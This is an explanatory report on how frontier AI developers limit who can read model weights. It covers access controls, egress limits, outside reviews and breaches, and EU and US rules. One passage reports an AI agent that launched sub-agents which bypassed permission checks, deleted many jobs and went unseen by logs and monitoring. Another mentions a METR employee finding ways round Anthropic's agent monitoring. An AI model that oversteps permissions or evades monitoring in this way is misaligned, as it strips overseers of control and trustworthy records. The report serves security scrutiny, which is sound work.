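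These controls make theft harder, but none of them caps the number of people with access. If 300 researchers each asked for access and a colleague approved every request, all 300 would have it. The hourly check limits how long a thief can use a stolen login, but it does not make an employee's permission expire, because she can log in again with a valid security key.

Anthropic does not publish its limit on outgoing data, and the protection depends almost entirely on that number. 2 TB of weights could leave in under five hours at one gigabit per second, but would take about 570 years at RAND's example rate of 400 KB an hour. Anthropic says only that its limit makes copying "more time-consuming and detectable", which could describe a limit set at either rate.

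The risk report also keeps the exclusion for sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access. Anthropic dropped this exclusion from its main policy.

Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. The 186-page report again lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. In February, Anthropic had marked a redaction on only one of the ten, the rule about a second approver. Anthropic may have found more weaknesses since then, or it may have become more careful about revealing them. Either way, readers cannot tell whether the redacted caveats affect the people who can read the weights.

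Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) contains the clearest statement that a developer has cut access. In early April, the company's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The effort reduced the number of human and software accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

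The post makes it hard to tell how many people lost access because it gives no totals. A cut from 1,000 accounts to 900 would fit its description as well as a cut from 1,000 to 50. It also groups systems that hold weights with systems that hold customer data, and people's accounts with software accounts. It covers only standing access, so someone who lost a permanent permission may still be able to request a temporary one.

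Anthropic described the effort more precisely, saying it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused development of most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. This shows that a frontier developer was willing to slow down for security. However, Anthropic does not separate the effect of reducing access from that of the other changes, so its account does not show how much a shorter access list slows research.

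### OpenAI

OpenAI described the security of its research computers in June 2024. Access to the storage that held research weights required approval from more than one party, and permissions for sensitive resources could expire. The research network could connect only to internet addresses on an approved list. Anthropic described similar controls in 2026. Such descriptions cover how a system should work, which may differ from how it works in practice. William Saunders told the Senate later in 2024 that engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls.

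The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked developers how they manage risks from models they use internally. OpenAI pointed to its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ranks dangerous abilities. It said that any model that had reached the "Critical" level, or was expected to, would need additional safety and security controls during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. OpenAI had no such model at the time, and it gave the same answer in another round of responses published in November 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Controls during development matter because a thief can steal the weights long before a model is released.

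The questionnaire also asked whether companies restrict access to "helpful-only" models, which do not refuse harmful requests. That question concerns who may send prompts to the model, not who may read its weights.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. Those controls may have reduced the number of people who could read Astra's weights, but OpenAI does not appear to have published that number from before or after the change.

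OpenAI's most recent statement on the subject responded to former employees' complaints that anyone with access to its main code repository could see details of many projects. The company told Reuters, in the November 2026 report carried by NDTV, that this repository does not contain all its code or its model weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. This is reassuring about one route to the weights, but not very surprising, since developers rarely keep files of several terabytes in a code repository. OpenAI did not say who can access the storage that holds the weights.

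Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's general security lagged behind its policies. In a New York Times story carried by DT Next, two employees said they had warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring and securing its newest models during testing. They said executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes security reports seriously but recognises "a need to move faster". The story concerns testing and software flaws, so it does not show that too many people could read the weights. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the story notes.)

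### Meta and xAI

Meta committed in 2023 to protect the weights of its unreleased frontier models and to give access only to people "whose job function requires" it, VentureBeat reported. If Meta employed 500 people to train models, it could give them all permanent access without breaking this commitment. Shah and colleagues propose a much stricter rule that ties access to current tasks, so only those who needed the weights that week would have access.

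xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 sets its security target by the type of attacker. The company says its standards are sufficient to prevent a motivated thief without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. An outsider cannot infer a headcount from this, and xAI has published much less than Anthropic about how it controls access.

### What outsiders have tested

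Nobody outside the companies appears to have published a check on who can read a frontier model's weights. The closest examples concern related systems. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has fixed some of them. The test did not target weight storage.

METR has also reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. For *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR staff used non-public evidence and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to indicate where confidential material had influenced their conclusions. The review covered the risk that AI will automate AI research, but a reviewer could examine access to weights in the same way. The reviewer could compare the list of people approved to read the weights with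 what their accounts can actually do, then publish the total without naming anyone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) already includes rules for choosing external reviewers of its risk reports and deciding what they may see.

Outside hackers can also reveal weaknesses in developers' security. The security firm Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal systems in July 2026. In October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models, according to NDTV. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. Neither firm is known to have reached any model weights, but this is weak evidence that the weights were secure, because the firms may not have tried to reach them.

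In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, and that the contractors could use it for about two weeks. Anthropic says nobody took any weights. That is consistent with Anthropic having kept access to prompting separate from access to the weights, though people who wanted free use of a model had little reason to try to copy it.

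Any check would also depend on complete records. Anthropic's August report describes a case where records were missing. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic discovered these agents through the damage, because neither its logs nor its automated monitoring covered them. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but cannot confirm it. If its records of who opened the weights had similar gaps, a reviewer relying on them would count too few people.

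### RAND's priorities two years later

RAND chose its urgent priorities in 2024 partly because frontier developers had not yet widely implemented them. Developers have since reported progress on several of them, as the table shows.

| RAND's priority | What has become public since | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise fewer people | Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with standing access but gives no totals | The company |
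| Keep copies on a few controlled systems | Anthropic blocks staff from saving weights to cloud storage outside its perimeter | The company |
| Harden the interfaces to the weights | Shah and colleagues say developers need interfaces that support ordinary training work | Nobody, since this is a proposal |
| Guard against insiders | Anthropic requires a second approver, but its protections are not meant to stop people who already have access | The company |
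| Invite skilled outsiders to attack the system | A METR employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents | The company and METR |
| Use confidential computing | Shah and colleagues consider it possible for training but disruptive | Nobody, since this is a proposal |

RAND did not publish which controls each company had implemented in 2024, so outsiders can't measure a particular developer's progress. The table also relies heavily on Anthropic, mostly because Anthropic publishes more. A developer that publishes less may have equally good controls or far worse ones.

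### What the rules require

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report who owned and possessed the weights of certain powerful models, and how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main rules now come from the European Union, California and New York, and none of them limits how many people can have access to model weights.

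The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. It is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures apply to models that pose what the EU calls systemic risk, unless a more capable model's weights are already public. Signatories agree to do the following for unreleased weights:

- authorise only the people and software that need access, and audit these permissions at least every six months
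- harden the interfaces to the weights, for example by limiting how fast they can output data
- limit the number of people who can reach the weights through an interface that is not hardened
- run background checks on employees and contractors who have access or might reasonably obtain it.

These measures resemble RAND's approach without its caps of 20 to 100 people. The EU lets each company decide who needs access and where to set the limit. A signatory may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same goal. A developer that authorised 1,000 people could therefore argue that it complied if it could explain why each needed access. The background checks also cover people who are not authorised readers but might reasonably obtain access, such as an administrator who could give herself permission.

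Six months between audits is long enough for unneeded access to build up. Suppose a developer has 200 authorised people, and 20 of them move to other work at a steady rate over six months. If only the audit removes permissions, about ten people will have access they no longer need on a typical day, and 20 will just before the audit. Permissions that expire after a week would almost eliminate the problem.

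California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. Developers may redact details to protect their security or trade secrets. They must follow their frameworks and review them every year. The law does not require them to limit access to people who need it or to cap the number of people with access.

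SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report a theft on that ground alone.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to bring it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act does not specify how many employees may have access to the weights.

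Without a new law, the European Commission could ask a developer how many people can read its model weights and through which interfaces. The AI Act already lets the Commission request the information it needs to check whether a provider of general-purpose AI complies, and that could include these details. The Commission would have to keep confidential business information secret, so the public might never see the answer.
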